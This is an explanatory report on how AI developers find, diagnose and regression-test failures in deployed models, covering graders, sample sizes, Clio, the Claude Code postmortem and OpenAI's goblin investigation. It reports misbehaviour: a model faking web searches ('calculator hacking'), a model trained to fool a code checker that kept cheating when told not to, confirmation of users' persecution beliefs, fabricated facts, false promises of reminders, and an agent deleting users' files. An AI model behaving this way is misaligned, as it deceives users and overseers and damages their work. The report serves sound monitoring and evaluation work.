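The gain is large, but a developer could easily overlook it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took the real conversations in which only the version with feedback had fixed the problem, and asked a stronger model which version was better. It chose the fixed version in 34% of the Gemini cases and 54% of the Qwen cases. A developer that uses a model to decide which complaints are justified may therefore discard some of the most useful ones.

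The figures for real conversations are rough. A person who checked whether the problems had been fixed agreed with the automatic verdicts at only 0.24, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors. Complaints also need sorting before anyone acts on them. A model classified only 48% of the real feedback as applying to everyone who might ask the same question. The rest was mostly personal, as when a user asked for a pasta recipe and only later said it should be vegan.

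### Public complaints and staff use

Public complaints can describe a failure that the developer has no test for, as happened with GPT-4o, and screenshots give the developer examples to try to reproduce. But people share what is funny, alarming or irritating. Someone who has asked a chatbot about their marriage has good reason to keep the conversation private, and someone who believes a chatbot when it confirms that they are under surveillance doesn't think there is anything wrong to report.

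Employees who use the product every day know how the model should behave and can report a strange reply directly to the people who trained it. Developers can also inspect staff use more closely. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI used about 120,000 employee sessions with Codex and had the complete state of the code at the time of each session.

But employees are not typical users. Software development makes up roughly 40% of Claude.ai use, and Sharma and colleagues found a moderate or severe risk in fewer than 1% of those conversations, compared with about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Staff who mostly use the model for programming would therefore rarely encounter these risks. There seem to be no published figures on how many failures staff catch before users do.

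### Graders on sampled traffic

A developer that runs a grader over random samples of production traffic can find failures without waiting for complaints and track how common each failure is over time.

Each grader needs a definition of the failure, and writing one takes a lot of work. For its project on mental distress, OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, that describe what such conversations look like and how the model should reply. The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's answers still agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, which limits how accurate any grader based on their judgment can be.

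Rare failures are also hard to count because false alarms can outnumber them. OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages contained possible signs of psychosis or mania, and bad replies to those messages must be rarer still. Suppose a failure occurs in 10 of every 100,000 responses, and a grader catches nine of those ten but also wrongly flags one ordinary response in 1,000. It will flag about 109 responses, only nine of them real failures, so the raw count will be about 11 times the true number. A stricter grader would raise fewer false alarms but miss more real cases, and OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of them.

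Grading can also be expensive, because the best graders are large models. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They first used a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to discard clearly irrelevant conversations, and then had the larger Claude Opus 4.5 grade the rest. In their tests, the first step kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations, so their estimate that 76 in 100,000 conversations carried a severe risk of distorting reality may be a little low.

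The main weakness of graders is that they find only the kinds of failure that somebody has defined. Williams and colleagues used 20 categories, and each grader labelled only the last reply in a conversation, so it could miss a fault spread over several replies. Some definitions depend on the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it answers. For example, "fabricated facts" covers statements that the model presents as true although its reasoning indicates they are false, so the category excludes false statements when the reasoning contains no sign of doubt. OpenAI warns that detection will get harder if future models write less legible reasoning or learn to hide their intentions in it.

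### How large the sample has to be

If a failure has prevalence p, the chance that one randomly chosen response does not show it is 1 − p. The chance that n independent responses all fail to show it is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a failure occurs once in 100,000 responses, a sample of 10,000 has about a 10% chance of including it at least once. For a 95% chance, the developer needs about 300,000 responses, since the required sample size is roughly 3 divided by the failure rate.

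| Prevalence per 100,000 | Chance of seeing it in 10,000 responses | Chance in 100,000 responses | Sample needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 3,000 |
| 10 | 63% | over 99.9% | 30,000 |
| 1 | 9.5% | 63% | 300,000 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 9.5% | 3 million |

By the same rule, if a grader finds no failures in 10,000 responses, the developer can be 95% confident only that the prevalence is below about 30 per 100,000. Potts and Sudhof cite a figure of 2.6 billion ChatGPT messages a day in June 2025. If each message received one reply, a failure in 1 of every 100,000 replies would have occurred 26,000 times a day.

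The formula assumes that the responses are independent. A developer learns less from ten replies in one long conversation than from ten replies to different people, so the effective sample size is often smaller than the number of responses.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses a more general version, in which each query i has its own probability pᵢ of producing the failure. The chance of at least one failure is then 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), and a few dangerous queries can account for most of it. This suggests a way to learn from a sample with no failures. The researchers calculated how likely the model was to give a harmful answer to each query, even if it would normally refuse, and used the ten highest probabilities to predict the highest one in a much larger set of queries.

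They tested this on prompts that asked how to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 900 queries to predict the worst result among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Such forecasts are useful for deciding where to look, but the method works only for behaviours that somebody has already defined, and the test queries must resemble those users will send.

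### Searching for failures that nobody has defined

An open-ended audit starts without a list of known failures. A model reads a large sample of responses and reports behaviour that looks wrong, and a second step checks whether that behaviour is new. If it is, the developer can write a definition and a grader for it. OpenAI's automated audit covered only new kinds of misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving the user, not everything that might annoy or harm people.

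Before examining GPT-5.4's production traffic, Williams and colleagues *preregistered* a prediction about it, meaning that they put it on public record in advance. They predicted that the traffic would contain no new type of misaligned behaviour with a prevalence of about 0.003% or more. They chose this threshold as follows:

1. They expected to sample a large number of responses, in the end about 700,000.
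2. They assumed that the audit would recognise any new type that appeared at least ten times in the sample.
3. They allowed for up to ten new types and wanted at most a 5% chance that any type above the threshold would appear fewer than ten times. Dividing the 5% among the ten types leaves 0.5% for each.
4. They calculated the prevalence at which a type has exactly a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times in 700,000 responses. The answer is 0.00286%, or 2.86 per 100,000.

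A failure at that prevalence would be expected to appear 20 times, twice the required ten, which leaves a margin for chance variation. A failure at 1 in 100,000 would almost certainly appear in the sample at least once but would have only about a 17% chance of appearing ten times. OpenAI's graders measured rates from 2.2 to 322 per 100,000 for the 20 known categories in GPT-5.4's traffic, so a new failure as rare as some of these could fall just below the threshold.

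The audit found no new type, as the researchers had predicted. How much this means depends on the second step, recognising a failure, because the calculation covers only the chance that a failure is sampled and assumes the audit will recognise it. If the sample contains ten occurrences and the audit has a 20% chance of recognising each one independently, it has an 89% chance of noticing at least one. If the chance of recognising each occurrence is 2%, that falls to 18%. If the auditing model classifies the behaviour as normal, it may never report it, however large the sample.

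Don-Yehiya and colleagues found some evidence of such shared blind spots. They had Gemini 3 Flash compare pairs of answers in which only one had fixed a planted error. It chose the corrected answer 87.7% of the time when it could repair the error without help, but only 72.2% when it had needed feedback. An auditor from the same model family as the model it audits might have similar trouble.

The direct evidence that OpenAI's audit works comes from one failure, *calculator hacking*, in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. The audit found this behaviour when the researchers ran it retrospectively, but they call the evidence limited because calculator hacking was fairly common.

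OpenAI's summary of its research, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 700,000 would contain three or four cases. That might be enough for a rough estimate if a grader already knows what to look for, but it is well short of the ten the audit needs.

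### Clio and the clustering of conversations

Anthropic's Clio (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) also searches for things nobody has defined, but it groups conversations instead of judging each one. Anthropic designed it so that analysts could study how people use Claude without reading their conversations. A model first summarises one aspect of each conversation, such as the task the user asked for, and leaves out private details. Clio then converts each summary into a list of numbers, with similar summaries getting similar numbers, and uses these to group the summaries into clusters. Finally, a model titles and describes each cluster and arranges the clusters from broad topics to narrow ones.

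Analysts can compare Clio's clusters of conversations by size, language or share of refusals. In a test with 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio put 94% into the right category. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Clio can reveal patterns that no single conversation shows. In one case, many accounts were asking Claude for search engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke the rules on its own, but together they exposed a coordinated spam operation, and Anthropic removed the accounts. Clio can also find faults in other detectors. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate how concerning each conversation was, then looked for clusters where Anthropic's safety classifiers disagreed with those ratings. The classifiers had often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they had wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons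 & Dragons creatures.

Clio is poor at finding rare failures because it discards clusters that contain too few conversations or accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) gives 50 conversations as an example of a minimum. With that minimum and a sample of 100,000 conversations, a failure would need to occur in about 50 of every 100,000 conversations to form a cluster that Clio keeps, even if Clio sorted every conversation correctly. With a sample of a million, it would need to occur in about 5 of every 100,000.

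Clustering can also miss a common failure if it groups conversations by something unrelated to that failure. When Clio groups conversations by task, false promises to set reminders might show up because the requests are similar. But flattery would be spread across essays, business plans and relationship advice, so it might not form a cluster.

Sharma and colleagues dealt with this by combining Clio with graders. They graded conversations for risk, then clustered descriptions of what the assistant and the user had done. They obtained 132 clusters from 7,200 conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distorting reality. In one cluster, Claude responded to claims of persecution with words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Across the clusters, the assistant usually reinforced what users already believed and rarely invented something outright. A developer can learn much more about what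 to fix from these clusters than from a prevalence figure, but someone had to define the risk first.

### What consent and privacy rules remove

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They excluded Temporary Chats, employees' conversations, and traffic from ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex and the API, which other companies use to build their own products. They also excluded conversations with file attachments, for technical rather than privacy reasons. Clio's published analyses likewise excluded Anthropic's business customers and all API traffic.

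These exclusions probably affect some kinds of failure more than others. People may well choose a temporary chat for questions about health, sex or legal trouble. Business customers often give the model long instructions and connect it to their own tools, which can cause faults that never occur in an ordinary chat. Because the sample excludes attachments, it contains no misread spreadsheets or invented quotations from contracts.

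Let s be the share of traffic that the developer can see, and let p₁ and p₂ be the prevalence of a failure in the visible and hidden parts. The true prevalence is

p = s·p₁ + (1 − s)·p₂

but the developer measures only p₁. In an invented example, 10% of conversations include an attachment, and in 200 of every 100,000 of these the model makes up a figure from the file. The overall prevalence is 20 per 100,000, so a random sample of 30,000 conversations would almost certainly include a case. In a sample without attachments p₁ is zero, and so is the chance of finding the failure, whether the developer reads 30,000 conversations or 30 million.

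Privacy measures can also hide failures in the conversations that remain. OpenAI automatically removed identifying information before its analysis, which could make it harder to notice when a model reveals someone's address. Sharma and colleagues could examine only one conversation at a time, so they could not tell whether a user became more dependent on Claude over several weeks.

Anthropic relaxes some of these rules when it investigates abuse. It runs Clio without the minimum cluster sizes, includes some API traffic and can trace results to individual accounts, although only a small number of authorised staff can see the results. Customers whose agreements prevent Anthropic from retaining their data remain excluded. A developer that cannot inspect traffic depends largely on customers to report faults, as users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, have done.

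## Reproducing a failure and finding its cause

In March 2026, users of Claude Code began to complain that it felt less intelligent. A complaint like this suggests that something is wrong but gives the developer nothing to test. The developer needs to find an input and conditions that reproduce the failure, then run them enough times to show that it happens more often than before. The developer also has to work out whether the fault lies in the model, the system prompt or the surrounding software, because a test that leaves out the faulty part will pass.

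Two accounts from April 2026 describe the search for a cause in detail. Anthropic traced complaints about Claude Code to its software and system prompt, and OpenAI traced ChatGPT's mentions of goblins to a reward signal.

### Three changes to Claude Code

Anthropic's 23 April postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, attributes the complaints to three changes in the *harness*, the software that gives the model its instructions, tools and conversation history. None of the changes altered the model's weights.

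| Change | In effect | Who was exposed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium reasoning effort as the default | 4 March to 7 April | Users who kept the default | Less intelligent work |
| Repeated deletion of earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Users who returned to a session after more than an hour | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tools |
| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Users of Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 | Worse code |

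The effort setting controls how long the model reasons before it acts. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the interface seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results much faster, so the company made it the default and told users in a dialog box. Most users kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting more visible, but the company reversed the change because of complaints. Its tests had measured the loss in quality, but it had misjudged how much users would mind. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* nevertheless counts this among the faults that the tests failed to catch.

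A programming error caused the deletion of earlier reasoning. Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the conversation history so that the model can see why it made each change to the code. Anthropic's servers also cache recent input, which makes the next request cheaper, but they discard the cache after a period without activity, so resuming an old session is expensive. To reduce this cost, Anthropic decided to delete the older reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour. Because of the bug, the software instead deleted all but the latest block of reasoning at every turn from then on.

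The model kept working with less and less record of its own reasons. The repeated deletions also stopped the cache from working, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits unusually fast. The complaints about forgetfulness and about usage limits therefore probably had the same cause.

The length limit was a response to Opus 4.7, which tended to be wordy. It limited the model to 25 words between tool calls (requests to read a file or run a program, for example) and 100 words in a final answer unless the task needed more. According to Anthropic, the limit hurt coding quality when combined with other prompt changes.

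Together these changes looked like a vague, general decline. On 1 April, a user who had set the effort to high and never left a session idle would have noticed nothing. A second user, on the default effort, would have got less careful work all day. A third, who also used high effort but left a session idle during a long meeting, would have come back to find Claude forgetful. Their reports would have contradicted one another. By 12 April, none of the three would have had a problem from these changes, and by 17 April all three might have. Anthropic says it began investigating in early March but at first found it hard to tell the reports from normal variation in user feedback.

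### Why staff and tests missed the caching bug

The caching bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and Anthropic's own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and few automated tests are likely to include such a pause. Anthropic calls this a corner case. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Willison (2026) disagrees, at least for heavy users. He had 11 such sessions open at the time and estimated that he spent more time in such sessions than in new ones.

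Two unrelated experiments then hid the bug from the engineers looking for it. One changed how Anthropic's servers queued messages and ran only inside the company. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so the engineers failed to reproduce it even when they tested the version that customers had. They needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

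Many employees were also using the build in which Anthropic tests new features, not the public one. The company has since promised that more of them will use the public build. It also reran its automated code reviewer on the faulty change. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 did not. But this was a single bug, and the engineers already knew which change contained it.

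Anthropic had a similar problem the year before. Its report *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a routing error that sent about 0.8% of requests for Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer conversations. Even if all of those requests had failed, the overall success rate would have fallen by only 0.8 percentage points, which a noisy evaluation could easily miss. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread requests across its servers began to increase the share of misrouted requests, which reached 16% in the worst hour. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as earlier ones, so some users had consistently bad sessions while others noticed nothing. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic's privacy rules also kept engineers from reading most of the affected conversations unless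 users had reported them.

Another fault that month had been hidden by an earlier workaround. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that their software for Google's TPU chips sometimes dropped the most probable token, and they added the workaround. In August 2025 they fixed what they thought was the cause and removed the workaround, which exposed a deeper bug. Its effects depended on which operations ran before it and on whether debugging tools were switched on, so investigating it could change the result. The engineers confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5. They could not reproduce it in Sonnet 4, but they reversed the change there too, as a precaution. Although a developer can make this kind of repair without confirming the fault, it has to reproduce a failure before it can build a regression test from it.

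### Removing prompt lines one at a time

Anthropic discovered the harm from the length limit through *ablation*, which means removing one part of a system and measuring what changes. The company had tested the instruction for several weeks before release and found no regression. During the investigation, its engineers removed individual lines from the system prompt and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April. The earlier tests presumably also compared results with and without the instruction, so the broader evaluations probably mattered more than the ablation.

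A drop of 3 percentage points could be due to chance, since the scores of the coding agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested varied about as much between identical runs. If a model normally solves 70% of its tasks, the developer would need about 3,800 independent runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 67% at the usual 5% significance level. Giving both versions the same tasks would reduce that number, because differences in difficulty would cancel out.

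Anthropic does not say how many runs it made, or whether the 3% drop is in percentage points or relative to the original score. It also tested several lines on several evaluations, so at least one score was more likely to drop by chance. But the drop appeared in two models, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Removing the line also had little downside, so even fairly weak evidence was enough to justify it.

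Removing prompt lines one at a time can mislead when the lines interact. Suppose two instructions both ask for brevity and either one alone lowers the score. If the developer removes one, the other still keeps the score low, so both appear harmless. If instead the score drops only when both are present, removing either one restores it, so both appear responsible. Anthropic's remark that the length limit did harm "in combination with other prompt changes" suggests something closer to the second case.

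The same problem affects xAI's diagnosis of its chatbot Grok, which posted offensive replies on X in July 2025. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reports that outdated instructions had been live for 16 hours. In the statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, xAI says it used "multiple ablations and experiments" to trace the replies to three lines in the instructions. One said that Grok was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct, and another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. The instruction to match tone is harmless in most conversations and probably caused offence only when the post was hateful and another line permitted Grok to offend.

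### What one user's logs could show

Before Anthropic published its postmortem, a heavy user of Claude Code had looked for a cause. In *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, benvanik (2026) had Claude analyse 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. InfoQ credits the same figures to an audit by Stella Laurenzo. From 30 January to 12 February, Claude Code read 6.6 files for every file it edited. From 8 to 23 March it read only 2.0, and a third of its edits were to files it had not recently read. The analysis attributed this to a new feature that hid the model's reasoning, because its rollout in early March "correlates precisely" with the decline.

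Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, who posts on Hacker News as bcherny, replied that the feature changed only the display and had no effect on how much the model reasoned. But it removed the reasoning from the transcripts on the user's computer. When Claude analysed those transcripts, it may have mistaken hidden reasoning for missing reasoning.

The user's own figures are also hard to reconcile with this explanation. Claude Code was already reading only 2.8 files per edit between 13 February and 7 March. The estimated length of its reasoning had fallen by 67% by late February, before the rollout began on 5 March. The user also ran one to three simultaneous sessions in February but five to ten or more in March, on more projects, which alone could have changed the figures. A script that caught Claude making excuses for stopping work fired 173 times after 8 March and never before, but the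 user had written it in response to those excuses, so the earlier count of zero is little evidence that they were absent before then.

The decline may still have been real. If it began in mid-February, the changes described in Anthropic's postmortem cannot fully explain it, because the earliest dates from March. Cherny suggested adaptive thinking as another possible cause. With this feature, which Anthropic released with Opus 4.6 on 9 February, the model sets how long it reasons at each turn.

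In a separate exchange, bcherny read five transcripts from a user who had reported invented facts. Usage records showed high effort on every request, so the default effort setting was not the cause. Claude had not reasoned at all in the turns where it invented something, such as a version number, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. This is a correlation from one user's sessions, and the turns may have differed in other ways. Rerunning the same turns with a setting that bcherny recommended, which forces a fixed reasoning budget, would have directly tested whether the lack of reasoning caused the errors. Anthropic's postmortem does not mention adaptive thinking, so its part in the complaints remains unclear.

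### When no single cause turns up

OpenAI investigated similar complaints about its own coding agent in October 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the Codex team first matched its own conditions to those of its customers as closely as possible. All employees moved to the public setup, and engineers deleted over 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn parts of the software on or off. A new feedback command let them trace a complaint to the exact hardware that produced the answer. A small group then spent a week thinking of possible causes and testing them one by one.

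The team combined slicing with controlled tests. It trained statistical models to relate hourly user retention to the hardware, software version, operating system, time of day and other features of each request. These models alone cannot separate the effects of bad hardware from the habits of the users whose requests reach it, so the team also ran the same evaluations on each type of hardware. The older machines did slightly worse, and OpenAI removed them.

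The investigation found several other small faults. One bug made the model switch languages mid-answer in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Codex also performed worse each time it replaced a long conversation with a summary to free up space, and this was happening in more and more sessions. The team ruled out other possible causes, including two months of prompt changes and two stray newline characters in each request. It concluded that there was no single large cause and that what people noticed was partly a change in how they used Codex.

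The team had still missed at least one serious fault. In *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, johnzfitch reports that every release since 1 October had been deleting settings that tell programs where to find certain software libraries. Programs that needed these settings usually still ran, but much more slowly. In his benchmark, one calculation took 2.71 seconds instead of 0.24. He reproduced the fault with a minimal test that inspected the settings from inside Codex, and reported it in January 2026. OpenAI accepted a fix the next day and thanked him in its release notes.

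The fault first appeared in version 0.43. OpenAI had run evaluations on every version from 0.40 onwards, so it compared versions from before and after the change. The evaluations presumably contained no program that needed the missing settings. A comparison like this can rule out a fault only for the kinds of task it includes.

### Tracing the goblins to a reward signal

OpenAI's goblin investigation began after users complained in November 2025, following the launch of GPT-5.1, that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. Staff started checking it for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen it use "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include those words. OpenAI found that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%. This did not seem alarming at the time, and the company looked more closely only after a larger increase with GPT-5.4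 a few months later.

A word may become more frequent because users are asking about different things, such as fantasy games, rather than because the model has picked up a habit. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) therefore recommends comparing the word's frequency with that in similar texts. In a later search, OpenAI found that mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were part of the same tic, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate in context.

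Slicing the traffic by personality gave OpenAI its first real lead, the concentration of 66.7% of the goblins in the 2.5% of responses that used the Nerdy personality. The ratio of the goblin rate there to the rate in all other responses is

(66.7 / 2.5) ÷ (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

so a Nerdy response contained about 78 times as many goblins as any other response, on average. OpenAI argued that a general internet fashion would have spread more evenly. That is reasonable, but it leaves at least three explanations. People who choose a nerdy chatbot may talk more about goblins themselves. The personality's system prompt, which asked for playful language, may have produced them directly. Or training may have taught the model to associate the two.

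To test the third explanation, OpenAI used Codex to compare the scores of reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with the scores of outputs from the same task that did not. Because the outputs came from the same task, differences in subject or difficulty could not explain a gap in the scores. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to outputs with either word in 76.2% of the datasets. If the words had no effect on the scores, the figure would have been around 50%.

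This shows that training favoured outputs with creatures in them, but not that the creature words themselves raised the score. Playful answers may score well and also contain more goblins. OpenAI could have checked this by replacing "little goblin" with "little problem" in a high-scoring answer and scoring it again, but it does not report having done so. Either way, reinforcement learning makes goblins more common, because it makes the whole of a high-scoring answer more likely. But if the signal rewards playfulness in general, removing the word "goblin" from the data may not fix the problem, because the model may use some other creature instead.

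### How the habit spread

OpenAI had applied this reward only when the Nerdy system prompt was present. To find out why the model also mentioned goblins without that prompt, the company tracked how often it did so during training, with and without the prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, using invented figures, mentions might have risen from 20 to 60 per 1,000 Nerdy responses and from 0.25 to 0.75 per 1,000 others. Both rates would have tripled, though nearly all of the additional goblin mentions in any single Nerdy conversation would still seem to come from the personality.

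OpenAI also describes a feedback loop. Training rewards playful answers that mention goblins, so the model writes more of them. Some of these answers then become examples for supervised fine-tuning, and the next version starts with a stronger habit. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin", so the model could have learned the habit from them, but the search does not show how much they contributed. To measure their effect, OpenAI would have had to train one model with those examples and another without them.

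In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment in which they fine-tuned small open models on answers that all mentioned goblins, varying the system prompt during training. One prompt copied the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. They measured how often the models mentioned goblins under the persona prompt from training and under other prompts.

| Goblin training | Mentions under the persona prompt | Mentions under other prompts |
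|---|---|---|
| Under persona prompts only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| With no system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| With no system prompt, then under persona prompts | 72.8% | 68.0% |

When models had seen goblins only under a persona prompt, the habit appeared almost only under that prompt. When they had first learned it with no system prompt, even later training under a persona prompt made goblins more common everywhere else, from 46.4% to 68.0%. This fits OpenAI's feedback loop explanation fairly well, since reused answers could bring goblins into the general training data, but it fits less well with the idea that the Nerdy reward was enough on its own to spread the habit.

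But these were small models that learned by imitation, while OpenAI used its reward in reinforcement learning, which may spread habits more easily. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model on programming problems with a checker it could fool. The model learned to cheat under a system prompt for an expert programmer. It then cheated in 42% to 55% of its answers under three other prompts, including one with an instruction not to cheat.

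OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins less often. OpenAI also removed the reward signal and filtered examples with creature words out of the training data, but these changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which was already in training. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality but still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did after the personality was retired, so by then the habit did not depend on the personality's system prompt. It is unclear from GPT-5.5 whether the reward or the reused answers contributed more to the habit, because its training presumably included both.

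When OpenAI employees tried GPT-5.5 in Codex, they immediately noticed its references to goblins. OpenAI added an instruction, which The Decoder reproduces, telling the model not to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they are clearly relevant. The instruction suppresses the habit but leaves it in the weights. OpenAI also published a short command that starts Codex without the instruction, so any user can see what the model does without it. OpenAI's account includes no measurements from a model trained after it removed the reward and filtered the data, so it does not show whether those changes worked.

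### From a suspect to a cause

Looking at existing traffic, rewards or data can narrow the search for a cause, but other differences may explain what the developer finds. An ablation gives much better evidence of cause because it changes one thing and keeps the rest the same.

| Method | What it can establish | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Slicing traffic | Where the failure is concentrated | Whether the system, the users or their requests make the difference |
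| Comparing outputs on the same task | That the task does not explain the difference | Whether another trait of the outputs does |
| Auditing reward signals | That training favoured outputs with the failure | How much of the failure the signal produced |
| Searching training data | That the model had examples to learn from | Whether it learned the failure from them |
| Ablation | That removing a part changes the behaviour, on the tasks in the test | How the part interacts with others, and what happens on other tasks |

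Developers don't ablate every suspected cause because some ablations take far more time and compute than others. Anthropic could delete a line from a system prompt and rerun its evaluations in a few days at most. To ablate a reward signal, OpenAI would have to repeat at least part of a model's training, once for each signal it suspected. It had good reason to remove the Nerdy signal on circumstantial evidence, since it had already retired the personality and no longer needed the signal.

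Some failures also have more than one cause. In July 2026, OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux explained why GPT-5.6 had deleted some users' files (quoted in Willison, 2026). Most of these users had given Codex full access to their computers without a sandbox, a barrier that limits what an agent can change. The model tried to redefine HOME, the setting that points to a user's personal folder, to use a temporary folder, and then deleted the personal folder by mistake. Either a more careful model or a sandbox would probably have saved the files. The developer therefore needs one test for whether the model attempts the deletion and another for whether the software stops it.

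## Building a regression evaluation from real failures

Once developers can reproduce a failure, they can save the conversation that caused it and test every later version of the model on that conversation. OpenAI has done this on a large scale since 2025. Its *Production Benchmarks*, which it also calls *Challenging Prompts*, contain difficult conversations from production traffic. Williams and colleagues describe these as prompts that had previously led a model to misbehave. OpenAI was still using the benchmarks in September 2026, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

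OpenAI publishes the scores but says little about how it makes each test item, so this section illustrates each step with the invented assistant that promises reminders it cannot set.

### From a conversation to a test item

A user writes: "Maya's inhaler runs out on Friday. Remind me on Thursday at five to ring Dr Okafor." The assistant replies that it has set a reminder, but it has not.

The developer first removes identifying details, here the names of the child and the doctor. Plausible substitutes are probably better than blanks, because users don't write messages full of "[REMOVED]". Editing can also remove whatever triggered the failure. If the model makes false promises mainly when a request sounds urgent, replacing the inhaler with "an item" may make the test useless, so the developer should measure the failure rate again after the edit.

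The next step is to cut the conversation off just before the false promise, leaving only the prefix. The prefix keeps the assistant's earlier replies, because the failure may depend on them. The test also keeps the system prompt, the list of available tools, any memories and search results, and the model's settings. A test that always started a new session could not have exposed Claude Code's caching bug, which appeared only after an hour's pause.

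Where to cut the conversation is less obvious when a failure develops slowly. If an assistant has agreed with a user's delusion for 30 messages, a cut at the end tests whether the new model can correct a situation that the old one created. A cut after the fifth message tests whether the new model would get into that situation. A model could fail one test and pass the other, so it makes sense to keep both.

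### Defining the failure and checking the grader

The developer then writes down what counts as a failure. For the reminder, the definition might be "The reply states or implies that the user will get a reminder, although no tool has created one." This covers "Consider it done!" as well as an explicit promise. It does not cover "Message me on Thursday and I'll list what to ask the doctor", because the assistant promises to act only after the user writes. Borderline cases like these belong in the definition, each with its correct verdict. OpenAI's guide on emotional reliance, for example, distinguishes healthy engagement from exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations.

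A grader applies the definition to each reply, and the developer has to check its verdicts against human labels. In a hypothetical check, people label 300 replies and find 60 failures. The grader catches 54 of them and wrongly flags 12 of the 240 good replies. It agrees with the people 94% of the time, but a grader that called every reply good would have agreed 80% of the time. The share of failures caught (90%) and the share of good replies wrongly flagged (5%) are more informative than overall agreement.

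With these two rates, the developer can correct the grader's results. If the true failure rate is p, the share of replies that the grader flags is

0.90p + 0.05(1 − p)

A repair that cuts p from 10% to 2% is a fivefold improvement, but the flagged share only falls by about half, from 13.5% to 6.7%. The true rate can be recovered by solving for p, which gives (flagged share − 0.05) / 0.85. This works only if the grader makes errors at the same rates on the new model's replies. A retrained model may learn to write "I'll keep Thursday in mind", a phrase new to the grader, so people should label some of the new replies too.

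The human labels can also be wrong. For GPT-5, OpenAI found that its grader for factual errors agreed with people on 75% of claims. When researchers inspected the disagreements, the grader tended to have correctly identified an error that people had missed. Inspecting disagreements is a sensible check, but it cannot find errors that both the grader and the people missed.

Sometimes a grading fault becomes visible only when a score changes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports a large drop on two tests of whether a monitor can detect misbehaviour from a model's chain of thought. One test planted a hint in the model's memory. In many of the cases counted against the monitor, the model's reasoning appeared to use the hint and the monitor flagged it, but a second grader found no effect on the final answer, so the test recorded a false alarm. OpenAI concluded that much of the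 drop might come from the evaluation, and said it would leave both tests out of future system cards until it had fixed them.

Once a grader works, the developer should freeze its instructions so that every model version is judged by the same standard. If the instructions have to change, the developer should recalculate the old model's results. Williams and colleagues recalculated GPT-5's results because OpenAI's graders had changed since its release.

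### Why the old model has to run again

An item enters the set because the model failed on it, but that failure may have been due to chance. A model that fails a prompt only 10% of the time will pass it on 90% of reruns. A developer who compares a passing rerun with the original failure will think they have fixed the model, even if nobody has changed it.

In practice, the collected failures include prefixes on which the model fails often and others on which it fails rarely. Suppose the model fails 80% of the time on 100 prefixes and 2% of the time on another 5,000. If the developer samples one reply to each, they collect about 80 failures from the small group and 100 from the large one. The old model's pass rate on these 180 items is 0% because only failures were collected. If the developer runs the unchanged model again, it fails about 64 of the 80 and 2 of the 100, so its pass rate rises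 to 63%. The right baseline is therefore the old model's score on fresh replies, and a repaired model has to beat 63%.

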